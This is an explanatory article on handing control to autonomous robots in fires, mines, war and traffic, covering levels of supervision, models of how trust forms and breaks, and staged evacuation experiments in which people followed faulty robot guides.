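# Handing control to autonomous robots in dangerous places: trust, dependence and who decides

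## What does it mean to hand control to a robot?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. A person hands control to a robot by letting it choose and carry out some of its actions without commanding each one. Engineers call the robot's ability to do this autonomy. Autonomy comes in degrees and may cover only some actions. For example, a robot may pick its own path across rubble while a person chooses which building it enters. The subject matters most in fires, mines, wars and traffic, where a wrong action can injure someone and checking every step is slow, risky or impossible. Research on it comes from robotics and from the psychology of automation, which studies how people work with machines that do part of a job for them.

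### Steering, watching and approving

In teleoperation, a person steers the robot directly from a distance. After a tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011, plant workers steered military-grade robots through the buildings to look for damage and radiation. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) report in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* that the workers had only brief training and drove the robots for hours in hazmat suits, at times with their radiation alarms going off.

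Supervised operation means that the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. In a 2019 preprint of the same paper, Chiou and colleagues describe a mobile robot in a maze-like test arena whose operator had a laptop, a joypad and a screen showing a map and the robot's camera view. The operator could drive with the joypad or click a point on the map and let the robot find its own way there, and could switch between the two at any moment. This arrangement, in which control shifts between person and robot during a task, is called variable autonomy.

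In unsupervised operation, nobody is watching the robot, or nobody watching could intervene in time. A driverless taxi comes close to this. Its passengers have no duty to drive, and although the company monitors its fleet, an employee in a distant control centre can hardly brake in time for a child who runs into the road.

Two more terms concern decision authority, which is the right to decide what is done, regardless of who does it. A human is in the loop if the robot cannot take a given action until a person approves it. Suppose a robot is watching a building and a civilian nearby needs help to get away. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose that the robot refer the choice between surveillance and rescue to a human teammate. That puts a person in the loop for this choice, even if the robot otherwise drives itself. A human is on the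 loop if the robot acts unless a person stops it. The driver of a car with hands-free steering is on the loop, since the car keeps steering until the driver takes the wheel.

If the person does not respond, a robot with a human in the loop does not act, while one with a human on the loop goes ahead. Everyday usage is looser, and many writers use "human in the loop" for any robot with a person somewhere near the controls.

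### Why dangerous places push towards unsupervised operation

Some of the work is in places people cannot enter. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, rescuers sent robots into voids under the rubble that neither people nor dogs could reach. In Ukraine, Russian drones have created what soldiers call a "kill zone" near the front. It has effectively shut out the ordinary vehicles that used to carry supplies and the wounded, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). By itself, this is a reason to use a robot, but a teleoperated one would do. It also means that nobody can walk over and free a robot that gets stuck.

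The case for autonomy gets stronger when a robot loses contact with its operator. A teleoperated robot needs a constant connection, but enemy jamming, bad weather and unfavourable terrain can interrupt a radio link, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but it limits the robot's range and can be cut by blast, shrapnel or rough ground. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) describes a ground robot that evacuated a wounded man near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a route that commanders judged too heavily mined and exposed for a conventional vehicle. The robot travelled about 12 kilometres each way over 12 hours. A drone hit it and it briefly lost communications, but the man survived. A robot that loses contact must either wait, exposed, or act without instructions.

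Some events also happen too fast for a person to react. Mercedes-Benz sold a system, Drive Pilot, that drove the car in dense motorway traffic at up to 95 kilometres an hour. *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's survey of electric cars, explains that drivers could take their eyes off the road but had to be ready to resume control with 10 seconds' warning. At 95 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 264 metres in that time. The system therefore had to handle whatever happened over that distance without the driver's help.

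### Why rescue and nuclear robots have mostly stayed teleoperated

These pressures have existed for decades, and teleoperation has well-known problems. The operators at the World Trade Center were short of sleep, could see little in the dust and poor light, and made mistakes. Yet Chiou and colleagues found in 2021 that robots in search and rescue, nuclear decommissioning and the inspection of hazardous sites were still mostly teleoperated, with little or no autonomy to help the operator.

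They gave three reasons. A partly collapsed building is unstructured and keeps changing, which makes it hard for software to plan a route. The work requires judgement based on incomplete information, such as whether a victim is alive, and sometimes requires talking to that victim. Industries where errors have serious consequences also tend to be conservative and do not trust autonomous systems. The robots at Fukushima had autonomous functions, but the people in charge operated them entirely by teleoperation.

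The last reason, unlike the others, concerns the people rather than the task. Even if better software removed the first obstacle and part of the second, people might still not switch it on. Webb and Hunt still contrast "existing teleoperated robots" with future ones that will have some autonomy, which suggests that little has changed since 2021, though this is a passing remark in a chapter about trust and not a survey.

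### Where robots work without continuous supervision

Surface mining is different, and has changed quickly since 2025. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) tracked 5,684 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in July 2026, of which 3,843 were in China. Mining Technology reported the firm's figures for China as 2,090 a year earlier and 562 the year before that. The global total includes trucks that are only "autonomous-ready", so fewer drive themselves, and the count doesn't show how closely people watch them. Across mining as a whole, people still operate most equipment. Mining Technology's *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* puts autonomous, autonomous-ready and remotely driven machines together at 4.2% of key mining equipment.

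Driverless taxis are the clearest case. The IEA counts about 8,000 of them in around 20 cities, after the fleet more than doubled in 2025. Waymo, the largest American operator, had 4,000 cars in 15 US cities by October 2026, according to Ramirez in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*. The reported plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027 rests on unnamed sources. These cars work inside a mapped area, usually a single city, and their companies monitor them as a fleet. *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (UA.News, 2026), summarising another outlet's report, notes that they also need staff who can take remote control in problematic situations. People therefore remain in the system, but nobody watches each car continuously, ready to brake.

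Most of Ukraine's military ground robots have a person at the controls, though they are easily mistaken for autonomous machines. RAND wrote in April 2026 that such vehicles are still mostly remotely operated, with autonomy only for specific tasks. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) also distinguishes "unmanned" from "autonomous" in describing a widely publicised assault without infantry. Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, more than four times the January figure, and their work is mostly haulage. In one Ukrainian brigade that Bidochko describes, roughly 19 of every 20 ground-robot tasks are logistics or evacuation.

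This may be starting to change. At the end of November 2026, a Ukrainian regiment announced that a ground robot had driven nearly 20 kilometres in combat conditions without human intervention. According to UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, soldiers had scanned the route beforehand with a laser sensor and built a three-dimensional model of the terrain. The robot then followed the planned route, recognising obstacles with its own cameras and sensors. This makes the robot less dependent on the radio link and lets operators watch for mines and drones instead of steering, which suggests that they supervised it for at least part of the way. Two days later, a rival claim to a world first appeared, for a 17-hour front-line route. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, notes that the company had earlier called its own first combat mission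 only "maybe" the world's first. Both accounts come from parties with an interest in them, and a handful of runs on prepared routes is a small part of 31,398 missions a month.

### Three people who hand over control

People who hand control to a robot can have quite different relationships to it. An evacuee, for example, might meet a robot in a smoky corridor and have to decide whether to follow it. The evacuee has probably never seen the robot before, has no controls or training, and cannot check whether its route leads out. An evacuee who follows the robot gives up the choice of route but is still the one in danger if the route is wrong. Researchers have staged such evacuations to see what people do.

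A supervisor hands control to a robot from a distance. UNIAN describes a Ukrainian soldier, call sign Akim, who directs ground robots from a basement less than 10 kilometres from the front. A supervisor like him has training, controls and usually the authority to call the robot back, but knows the scene only through the robot's sensors. If the robot makes a mistake, the harm falls mainly on other people and on the robot.

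The occupant of a vehicle is inside the robot and exposed to the same dangers. How much the occupant must do varies. In about half of the new cars sold in 2025, the system could handle steering and speed together, but the driver had to stay ready to take over at once. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot gave the driver 10 seconds to take over. In a driverless taxi, the occupant does nothing. Outside China, carmakers are pulling back from arrangements like Drive Pilot's. The IEA reports that Mercedes-Benz dropped Drive Pilot from its latest model update in early 2026, in favour of systems that work in more places but keep the driver responsible throughout.

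One person can fall between these types. A wounded soldier on a robotic stretcher is an occupant without controls, while a supervisor drives from elsewhere. A platoon commander told reporters that the wounded do not always agree to travel this way, so the person who hands over control may not be the one who bears the risk.

### Trust and reliance

Whether any of these people let the robot act depends partly on trust. The standard definition comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on why people use automation badly. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If the outcome were certain, or if nothing could go wrong for the person, they would not need to trust the agent.

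Reliance is the behaviour of letting a robot act or following its advice, whatever one feels about it. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance most when the machine is too complex and the situation too unforeseen for a person to understand the machine fully. Fires and minefields often create these conditions.

Trust in a robot and reliance on it do not always go together. Bidochko reports that a Ukrainian soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Ukrainian forces lost six ground robots trying to retrieve him, and the seventh brought him back alive. By the fifth or sixth attempt, a commander might well have expected the next robot to fail and sent it anyway, because the alternative was to send people. Relying heavily on a robot despite having little trust in it can be sensible if the other options are worse. A supervisor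 may also trust a robot completely and still steer it by hand because regulations require it.

Overtrust is trusting a robot more than its actual reliability in the situation warrants, and undertrust is trusting it less. Calibration is how closely trust matches reliability. Because reliability can change with the situation, the same level of trust can be well calibrated in one place and too high in another. For example, a hypothetical robot's gas sensor might give a correct reading 95 times in 100 in clean air but 60 times in 100 in thick dust. A firefighter who expects 95 correct readings in 100 everywhere is well calibrated in a lobby with clean air but overtrusts the robot in a dusty basement.

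Lee and See use separate terms for mistaken behaviour. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, by inadvertently violating the assumptions on which it works, and disuse is rejecting what it can do. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree, because a machine may have many modes and a person may use only some of them. The decision at Fukushima to leave the robots' autonomous functions off may have been disuse that grew from undertrust, but only if those functions would have worked in a wrecked reactor building.

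Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines at all. They hold that to trust someone is to count on their good will or commitment, which is why broken trust is a betrayal. On this view, people can rely on a robot as they rely on a ladder, but they cannot trust it, because it has no good will to count on. Lee and See's definition requires only an expectation of help under risk, and by that definition people plainly do trust robots. The dispute is therefore partly about the word "trust", but research on human-robot teams has come to acknowledge that it is not only about the word. Webb and Hunt separate the performance side of trust from its moral side, and treat trust as a mixture of capability, predictability and integrity. They doubt that robots can keep themselves aligned with human values in morally sensitive situations, and leave that responsibility with the human members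 of the team. If so, a person could be right to expect a robot to find the stairs but wrong to expect it to weigh one life against another.

### A building with a suspected gas leak

An invented case can illustrate these terms. It has some basis in research, as Webb and Hunt refer to an experiment aimed at search by teams of firefighters, each operating more than one robot.

A caller reports a smell of gas in a four-storey block of flats. A firefighter stands outside the cordon with a tablet and two tracked robots, each with a camera, a gas sensor, a microphone and a loudspeaker. One robot goes down to the basement, where the boiler is. The other climbs the stairs to look for residents. A man on the second floor has not heard the alarm. Nobody knows yet whether there is a leak, where it is, or how much gas has collected.

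The firefighter cannot steer both robots at once. At first she teleoperates the stairwell robot, because the stairs are cluttered, and lets the basement robot drive itself while she glances at its camera picture. She is on the loop when the robots move along corridors, so either one keeps going unless she stops it. Forcing a door can make a spark, as metal hits metal, so she is in the loop for that and the robot must wait for her approval. The man on the second floor is about to become an evacuee, and a robot he has never seen will direct him.

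Concrete and steel weaken the radio signal below ground. If the link to the basement robot drops just as its gas reading starts to climb, the firefighter loses the picture and can no longer stop the robot, which then acts unsupervised.

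## How does a person come to trust a robot, and lose that trust?

Suppose the link to the basement robot comes back after three minutes, and the robot reports no gas near the boiler. The firefighter has to decide whether to believe the reading and whether to let the robot carry on by itself. Her decision will depend on how readily she trusts machines in general, how much danger the residents are in, and what she has seen this robot do, including its three minutes out of contact.

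### Where trust comes from

These influences match a scheme that Hoff and Bashir proposed in 2015. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust machines, situational trust depends on the circumstances, and learned trust comes from experience of the machine. According to Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, dispositional trust predicts how much a person trusts a machine at first, but matters less as they gain experience of it. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, observed this initial effect with an on-screen AI assistant. Before seeing any of its answers, those of the 240 participants who were more inclined to trust automation expected it to be more accurate.

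Lee and See divide the beliefs behind trust into beliefs about a robot's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). The difference matters when conditions change. A firefighter who has seen ten correct gas readings in clean air knows something about how the robot performs in clean air. If she also knows how dust affects the sensor, she can expect worse readings in a dusty basement before she sees a wrong one.

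Hancock and colleagues have twice pooled the research on trust in robots in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into average effects. They express these as correlations, where 0 means that two things are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall in perfect step. Their 2011 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26 between trust and the factors that researchers had studied, with the robot's performance and other attributes contributing most. For the 2021 update, Kalluri gives these figures:

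| Factor | Correlation with trust | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's performance, such as its reliability | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.65 | 66 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as transparency | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.52 | 24 |
| The person's ability | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.36 | 12 |
| The person's characteristics, such as propensity to trust | 0.22 | 0.14 to 0.30 | 19 |
| The team | 0.27 | 0.15 to 0.38 | 8 |
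| The task | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 | 13 |

These figures are second-hand and need some caution. Kalluri says in one place that the update covers 69 studies and in another that it covers 142. The larger number is the sum of the last column, so it may count some studies more than once. It is still plausible, as the ranking implies, that people trust robots mainly because the robots work. But a correlation of 0.60 accounts for only 36% of the variation in trust (0.60 squared), which leaves most of it unexplained.

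### How trust moves from one event to the next

Most of this research measured trust once, usually at the end of an experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, object that two people can report the same trust at that point while one is gaining confidence and the other is losing it. They built a model that tracks trust from event to event and is consistent with three earlier findings: a person's current trust depends on their trust a moment earlier, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as the person gains experience with the robot.

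The model describes a person's trust with two numbers, a and b. Each time the robot succeeds, a grows by a fixed amount, and each time it fails, b grows by a different fixed amount. Expected trust is a/(a+b), which lies between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The two numbers set the shape of a Beta distribution, a curve that spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1 and becomes narrower as a and b grow. The starting values and the two amounts differ between people, and Guo and Yang estimate them from the person's own trust ratings and those of people who used the robot before.

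In an invented example, a firefighter starts with a = 6 and b = 4. A correct gas reading adds 1 to a, and a wrong one adds 3 to b.

| What happens | a | b | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Eight correct readings | 14 | 4 | 0.78 |
| One wrong reading | 14 | 7 | 0.67 |
| Ten more correct readings | 24 | 7 | 0.77 |
| An eleventh | 25 | 7 | 0.78 |

One wrong reading undoes more than half of the trust that eight correct ones had built, and the robot then needs eleven more correct readings to bring trust back to 0.78. The effect also depends on when the mistake happens. If the first reading had been wrong, trust would have fallen by 0.14, to 0.46. After 80 correct readings, the same mistake would lower it by only 0.03, because a and b would already be large.

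The model also implies a level at which trust settles. If the robot is right 90% of the time, this firefighter's trust approaches 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 3), or 0.75. If trust and reliability can be measured on the same scale, her trust will always be a little lower than the robot's reliability. That may be reasonable where a missed leak does far more harm than a correct reading does good, but her trust is then no longer just an estimate of how often the robot is right.

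Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. An automatic detector, which was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, helped them, and they rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang gave the model each participant's first ten ratings and then only every tenth one. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models that they had adapted to use the same information. For most participants, a failure did affect trust more than a success.

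Some people did not behave like the firefighter. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the model closely; "oscillators", whose trust kept rising and falling; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants reported almost no trust throughout. A robot that relied on the model would misjudge such people's trust.

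### What the Beta model leaves out

Guo and Yang note that, for simplicity, the model assumes that the robot's ability stays constant, that each task ends in either success or failure, and that the person learns the result at once. Work in dangerous places often violates all of these assumptions. Dust can degrade a sensor during a search, a map can be right about three rooms and wrong about the fourth, and nobody may find out until the next day that a robot drove past a casualty.

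The order of events also makes no difference. The firefighter's trust ends at 0.67 whether the failure comes before or after the eight successes, although she might well feel differently about a robot that had just failed. The cause of a failure makes no difference either. A lost radio signal and a broken sensor both add 3 to b, even though only the broken sensor is a reason to doubt the next reading. In Lee and See's terms, the model covers beliefs about performance but not about process or purpose.

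Experience with one task can also affect what people expect in another. Biswas and colleagues gave participants an on-screen assistant that was scripted to be right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher (out of 100) at the end of one task began the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, beliefs moved in the right direction but at about half the rate that probability theory prescribes. If people judge robots in the same way, which Biswas and colleagues did not test, a firefighter who has watched a robot climb stairs well may expect too much of its gas sensor.

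### Trust in a team formed on the spot

In an emergency, people often have no past experience with the robot. Researchers use the term "swift trust" for the provisional trust that lets strangers in a temporary team start work at once. People base this trust on what they already believe, such as the reputation of whoever sent the robot, and on surface cues, such as how the robot looks and moves.

Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024) studied how such trust breaks in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*. In December 2023, they recruited 22 people at a former department store in Bristol, England. Twenty were members of the public, one was a police officer and one was a firefighter, and all had little or no experience with robots. The researchers asked each participant to imagine being a firefighter checking a building for gas leaks after a fire, with two wheeled robots, each less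 than half a metre long.

Participants searched an area of about 200 square metres for ten printed codes that stood for gas pipework. Five marked safe valves, which participants could scan without a robot for one point each. For each of the other five, which marked damaged pipes, the participant had to call one of the robots with a tablet and wait next to it for ten seconds while it scanned a second code near the floor. This earned five points. For half the participants, the robots stopped responding between the third and the sixth minute. The tablet displayed a warning of a possible communications problem, and anyone who called a robot then saw a message that it was unavailable. The robots kept following their planned route during this time.

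After the search, participants who had lost communication reported significantly less trust than the others. They also sent the robots more messages (about 35 on average, compared with 12) and took longer (8 minutes 28 seconds, compared with 6 minutes 15 seconds). The set-up explains part of this difference, since several participants stood pressing the call button while nothing happened.

In the interviews, participants interpreted the robots' silence differently. Some thought the robots were busy with something more important, while others found them rude or selfish. One participant at first suspected a signal fault, but after three or four unanswered calls began to wonder whether the robots had "an integrity issue". Another said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." Some trusted the robots again once they responded, though less than before, and one participant described returning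 to "half trust".

Several participants were also sure that one robot was faster than the other, although the two had identical hardware. The robots gave so little information that people apparently read a lot into small details. A message explaining the silence might have helped, but Milivojevic and colleagues did not compare different messages. The experiment had eleven people in each group and involved no real danger, so it is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how much trust a real crew would lose.

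### A robot without a hidden operator

Two experimenters remotely steered the Bristol robots, which appeared to be autonomous, and none of the participants said they suspected this. Researchers call the method "Wizard of Oz", after the story in which a man behind a curtain operates the wizard. They can use it to stage the same failure for everyone, but participants don't see the clumsier failures of real autonomous robots, such as misheard words and long pauses.

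Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied 29 people at a Canadian university in late 2025. Each spent about 25 minutes alone in a room with a small talking robot, trying to solve a mystery about a missing laboratory robot. Software ran the whole conversation, without a hidden operator. In one task, participants had to identify a culprit among 24 suspects by asking the robot yes-or-no questions. In the other, they searched technical records for the missing robot's location and could ask for help. One version of the robot offered help and encouragement when a participant seemed stuck or frustrated, while the other mostly answered questions.

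Participants rated the encouraging robot much higher on two trust questionnaires, at 67 against 39 out of 100 on one and 77 against 59 on the other. Their accuracy was about the same with both robots, at 66% and 60%, a difference that could easily be chance. Across individuals, overall accuracy was also almost unrelated to trust. The robot's encouraging manner may not have been the only reason for the higher ratings. It also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, against 68% for the other robot, so it may have deserved some of the extra trust.

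These ratings leave out five participants whom the robot could hardly understand. With all 29 included, the advantage shrank to about 7 points on each questionnaire, and the range of plausible values included zero. A friendly manner is of little use if the robot cannot follow what people say, and speech would be harder to recognise amid noise, smoke masks and panic than in a quiet university room. This was a pilot study of a harmless puzzle, so it is weak evidence about how trust forms under threat. It does show that people can come to trust a robot that really runs itself more, even when they do not clearly achieve more with it.

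### Apologies, explanations and promises

After a failure, a robot can try to repair trust by apologizing, explaining what went wrong, promising to do better or denying that it was at fault. According to Webb and Hunt, a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert did not find any of these methods better than the rest. Apologies worked better soon after the failure than later, explanations worked less well when the failure was severe, and promises had no consistent effect of their own. Kalluri cites a later experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which none of these methods fully restored a robot's trustworthiness after three failures.

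Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, measured people's trust in a robot at each step as it succeeded, failed and apologised. Thirty students in Virginia worked with a four-legged robot that had an arm, a screen and a loudspeaker. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall, and in the other it counted the bricks left in storage. It first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, as scripted, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance.

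When the robot fetched bricks, average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 out of 100 after the success, fell to 57.0 after the failure and returned to 65.6 after the apology, so participants regained 44% of the trust they had lost. For counting, trust was 74.2 after the success, 54.1 after the failure and 61.8 after the apology, a recovery of 38%. However, every participant received the apology, so the recovery may have come partly or wholly from a little time passing or from answering the same questions again.

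In answers to individual questions after the robot apologised in the brick-fetching task, participants rated it as friendlier and easier to communicate with than they had expected at the outset, but their belief in its competence recovered only partly. This makes sense, since an apology contains no evidence that the robot can find the right brick. Among the five participants with the most negative attitudes to robots, trust fell further after the first apology. The group is too small to prove much, but several of the sceptics said that on a noisy building site with time pressure, they would rather the robot corrected its mistake at once.

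Correcting the mistake gives the person new evidence, but regaining trust may take a lot of it. In the Beta model example, the invented firefighter needed eleven correct readings to make up for one wrong one. A search of a four-storey building may end before the robot has given that many.

### Lowering trust on purpose

Webb and Hunt include "trust dampening", or deliberately lowering trust, for cases where the person trusted the robot too much to begin with and repair would be the wrong aim. One method is to warn the person in time that the robot may be reaching its limits. For example, a robot whose gas sensor becomes less reliable in thick dust could warn the firefighter as it enters the dust. If the warning works, she relies less on its readings in the dusty basement but as much as before in the lobby. Naderi and colleagues mention another method, showing how confident the robot is in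 each result.

Both methods assume that the robot can recognise its own limits. They also have less evidence behind them than repair does, because researchers have mostly tried to raise trust. This gap is serious for dangerous work, where overtrust can kill. Researchers who staged evacuations have found that people may follow a plainly unreliable robot.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

The Bristol team, Naderi and colleagues, and Heron and Lau all used versions of the Trust Perception Scale, a questionnaire in which people rate how often a robot is, for example, reliable or predictable. This makes their results easier to compare, but people can understand the words differently. One Bristol participant would not speak of trust at all and said they merely relied on technology. People also give their ratings after the event, since they can't fill in a form during a fire.

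Behaviour is easier to observe during a mission. A researcher, or the robot itself, can record how often a person gives the robot a task, how closely they watch it and how often they overrule it. The person's movement may also indicate trust. In *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Webb, Milivojevic and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the Bristol data to compare the paths of people and robots. Trust tended to develop more favourably over the session in participants whose movements were more closely synchronised with a nearby robot's.

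Moving in step with a robot may build trust in it, or trust may lead people to move in step. *In Sync* (2023) supports the first possibility. In its laboratory experiment, people gave higher trust ratings to a robot that moved in sync with them than to one that moved at random or only waved from side to side. If a robot can raise trust by matching someone's movements, synchrony is a less useful measure of whether that trust is deserved.

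Researchers can measure heart rate, sweating and eye movements to gauge trust without asking questions, but these measures require sensors and are hard to interpret in dangerous places. Webb and Hunt list heart rate as a possible sign of both trust and how dangerous the surroundings are, so in a fire it would be difficult to tell which of the two a change in heart rate reflected.

People's answers to questionnaires about trust can also differ from their behaviour. In Bristol, losing communication with the robots lowered participants' reported trust but not the number of tasks they completed with a robot. Only a robot could scan the damaged pipes, so participants who trusted the robots less still went back to them once the link returned. Their behaviour reflected the rules of the task as much as their attitude, as with the commander in Ukraine who sent a seventh robot after losing six.

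Naderi and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Average trust was 61.0 at the end of the second task, only about four points lower than at the end of the first, but the share of participants willing to give the robot another chance fell from 90% after one failure to 63% after two. Participants only stated this intention and did not have to act on it. Still, the drop suggests that some people reach a point where they stop delegating while the average trust rating barely changes, so a supervisor who watched only the ratings would miss it.

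### Enough trust for the task

Since trust keeps changing, Webb and Hunt argue that a team should keep it sufficient for the task at hand, not just repair it after failures. They call this "trust satisficing"; to satisfice is to settle for what is good enough. How much trust is enough depends on what could go wrong. A slow robot that maps an empty building needs little, while a drone that flies near civilians needs much more. The trust needed can therefore rise during a mission even if the robot has done nothing wrong.

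Under their proposal, the crew answers a trust survey before the mission and learns how the robot makes decisions and where it is likely to fail. During the mission, each robot estimates how far it can trust each teammate and how far each teammate trusts it. If the firefighter gives the robot fewer tasks, overrules it more often or keeps her distance, the second estimate falls. The robot might then explain itself, or a person might take over more of the control so that the task requires less trust. Afterwards, the team compares the estimates with the mission records and asks whether another response would have worked better. An improvised team would have to skip some of these steps.

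Webb and Hunt present this as an outline and acknowledge that the measures it depends on need more research. In the Bristol data, for example, a robot that counted joint tasks would have detected no loss of trust. The number of messages changed sharply, but a robot could not have determined from the count alone whether the change meant distrust, confusion or impatience.

Trust can also be sufficient for a task without being deserved. Suppose a task requires trust of 0.8 and the basement robot's sensor is right 60 times in 100. If the robot persuades the firefighter to trust it at 0.8, the search will go smoothly until she acts on a wrong reading. Heron and Lau's encouraging robot suggests that a machine could gain such trust through its manner. Webb and Hunt's framework allows for this case with trust dampening and a shift of control to the person, but choosing correctly between raising and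 lowering trust requires that someone, or the robot itself, have an accurate estimate of the sensor's reliability in that basement.

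## Do people in danger follow a robot that is wrong?

In the gas-leak example, the stairwell robot reaches the man on the second floor, announces over its loudspeaker that there may be gas in the building, and heads for the back stairs. He has seconds to decide whether to follow it.

Researchers have staged fires, shootings and drone strikes to see what people do. In the best-known experiment, every participant followed the robot, including those who had just seen it lose its way. In later experiments, the share who followed ranged from 12% to 95%, partly because the experiments tested quite different things.

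### The Georgia Tech fire experiment

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 26 people at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Each received $10 and did not know the experiment would include an emergency, according to *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a slide presentation by Wagner, one of the researchers.

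In Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), each participant met a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and followed it to a conference room. As in the Bristol experiment, a hidden researcher steered the robot. It took an efficient route for 13 participants and navigated badly for the other 13, for example by entering the wrong room and circling there twice before going on to the right one.

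In the conference room, the participant closed the door, completed a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. While they did this, the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off a smoke alarm. When the participant opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which now had bright red lights and white arms. It used the arms to point to an exit at the back of the building. The participant could instead leave by the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

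All 26 followed the robot. The researchers had expected those who had seen it navigate badly to refuse. They had some reason to, because participants in their computer simulations of evacuations did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes one set of simulations, in which people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a robot guide.

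The most relevant group had only 13 people. If one person in five would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would still contain no refusers about one time in 18. The result is therefore good evidence that most people in this situation would follow the robot, but it doesn't rule out a sizeable minority who would refuse.

### A broken robot and a dark room

The researchers then ran three small follow-up studies with 16 more people. In some trials, the robot stopped moving during the walk to the conference room, and an experimenter told the participant that it had broken down. In another follow-up, with six people, the robot made its mistake during the emergency, pointing to a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway and no visible way out.

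According to Gizmodo, two of those six squeezed past the furniture into the dark room, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. When asked later, all six said they would not trust the robot again.

Robinette told R&D World that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited with it and three left by the marked exit. Subtracting the main study and the dark-room group from these totals shows that nine of the ten people in the other two follow-ups followed the robot. An experimenter's announcement that the robot had broken down therefore seems to have made little difference, though ten people are too few to detect a small effect.

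Everyone in the main experiment followed a robot that had made mistakes earlier, but in the separate dark room test, only a third of a very small group followed one that was visibly wrong at the time. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as writing that errors during the emergency were the only method they found to stop people from following the robot.

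### Following a robot that works

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger test with 112 people, some alone and some in groups. The researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. The paper reports that 95.28% followed the robot. That percentage matches 101 out of 106 people, so it probably leaves out a few participants.

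*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a later study that recreated an earlier physical experiment in virtual reality to test whether people behave the same way there. The researchers registered their plan in advance. In both versions, people followed a robot to a location and began reading an article. A fire alarm then sounded, and the robot tried to lead them to a distant exit although familiar ones were closer. Exit choices, evacuation times and trust in the robot were similar in both versions, which makes virtual reality a more credible way to study emergencies that researchers cannot safely stage.

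Neither experiment tested a faulty robot, so a high follow rate in either isn't evidence of overtrust. The longer route can be the right one. People tend to leave a building by the door they entered through, and Wagner's slides cite the Station nightclub fire of 2003, in which 100 people died, as an example of what can happen at choke points. A robot that persuades people to use another exit is doing what its designers want. The 95% figure would be alarming only if people followed just as readily when the robot was wrong. The evidence for that from tests with a real robot and a real alarm is still mainly the small Georgia Tech experiment.

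### A crowd running the other way

Participants at Georgia Tech had only the robot to guide them when they faced the smoke, but real buildings usually have other people in them. *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) cites research showing that evacuees rarely panic and tend to form calm crowds and follow them.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, tested whether people would follow a robot or a crowd in an on-screen simulation of an office. The robot first led the participant to a meeting room by a roundabout route that included a figure of eight around some cubicles. When an emergency then began, a countdown showed how long the participant had to get out. A crowd of animated figures ran left while the robot pointed right. The two exits were equally far away.

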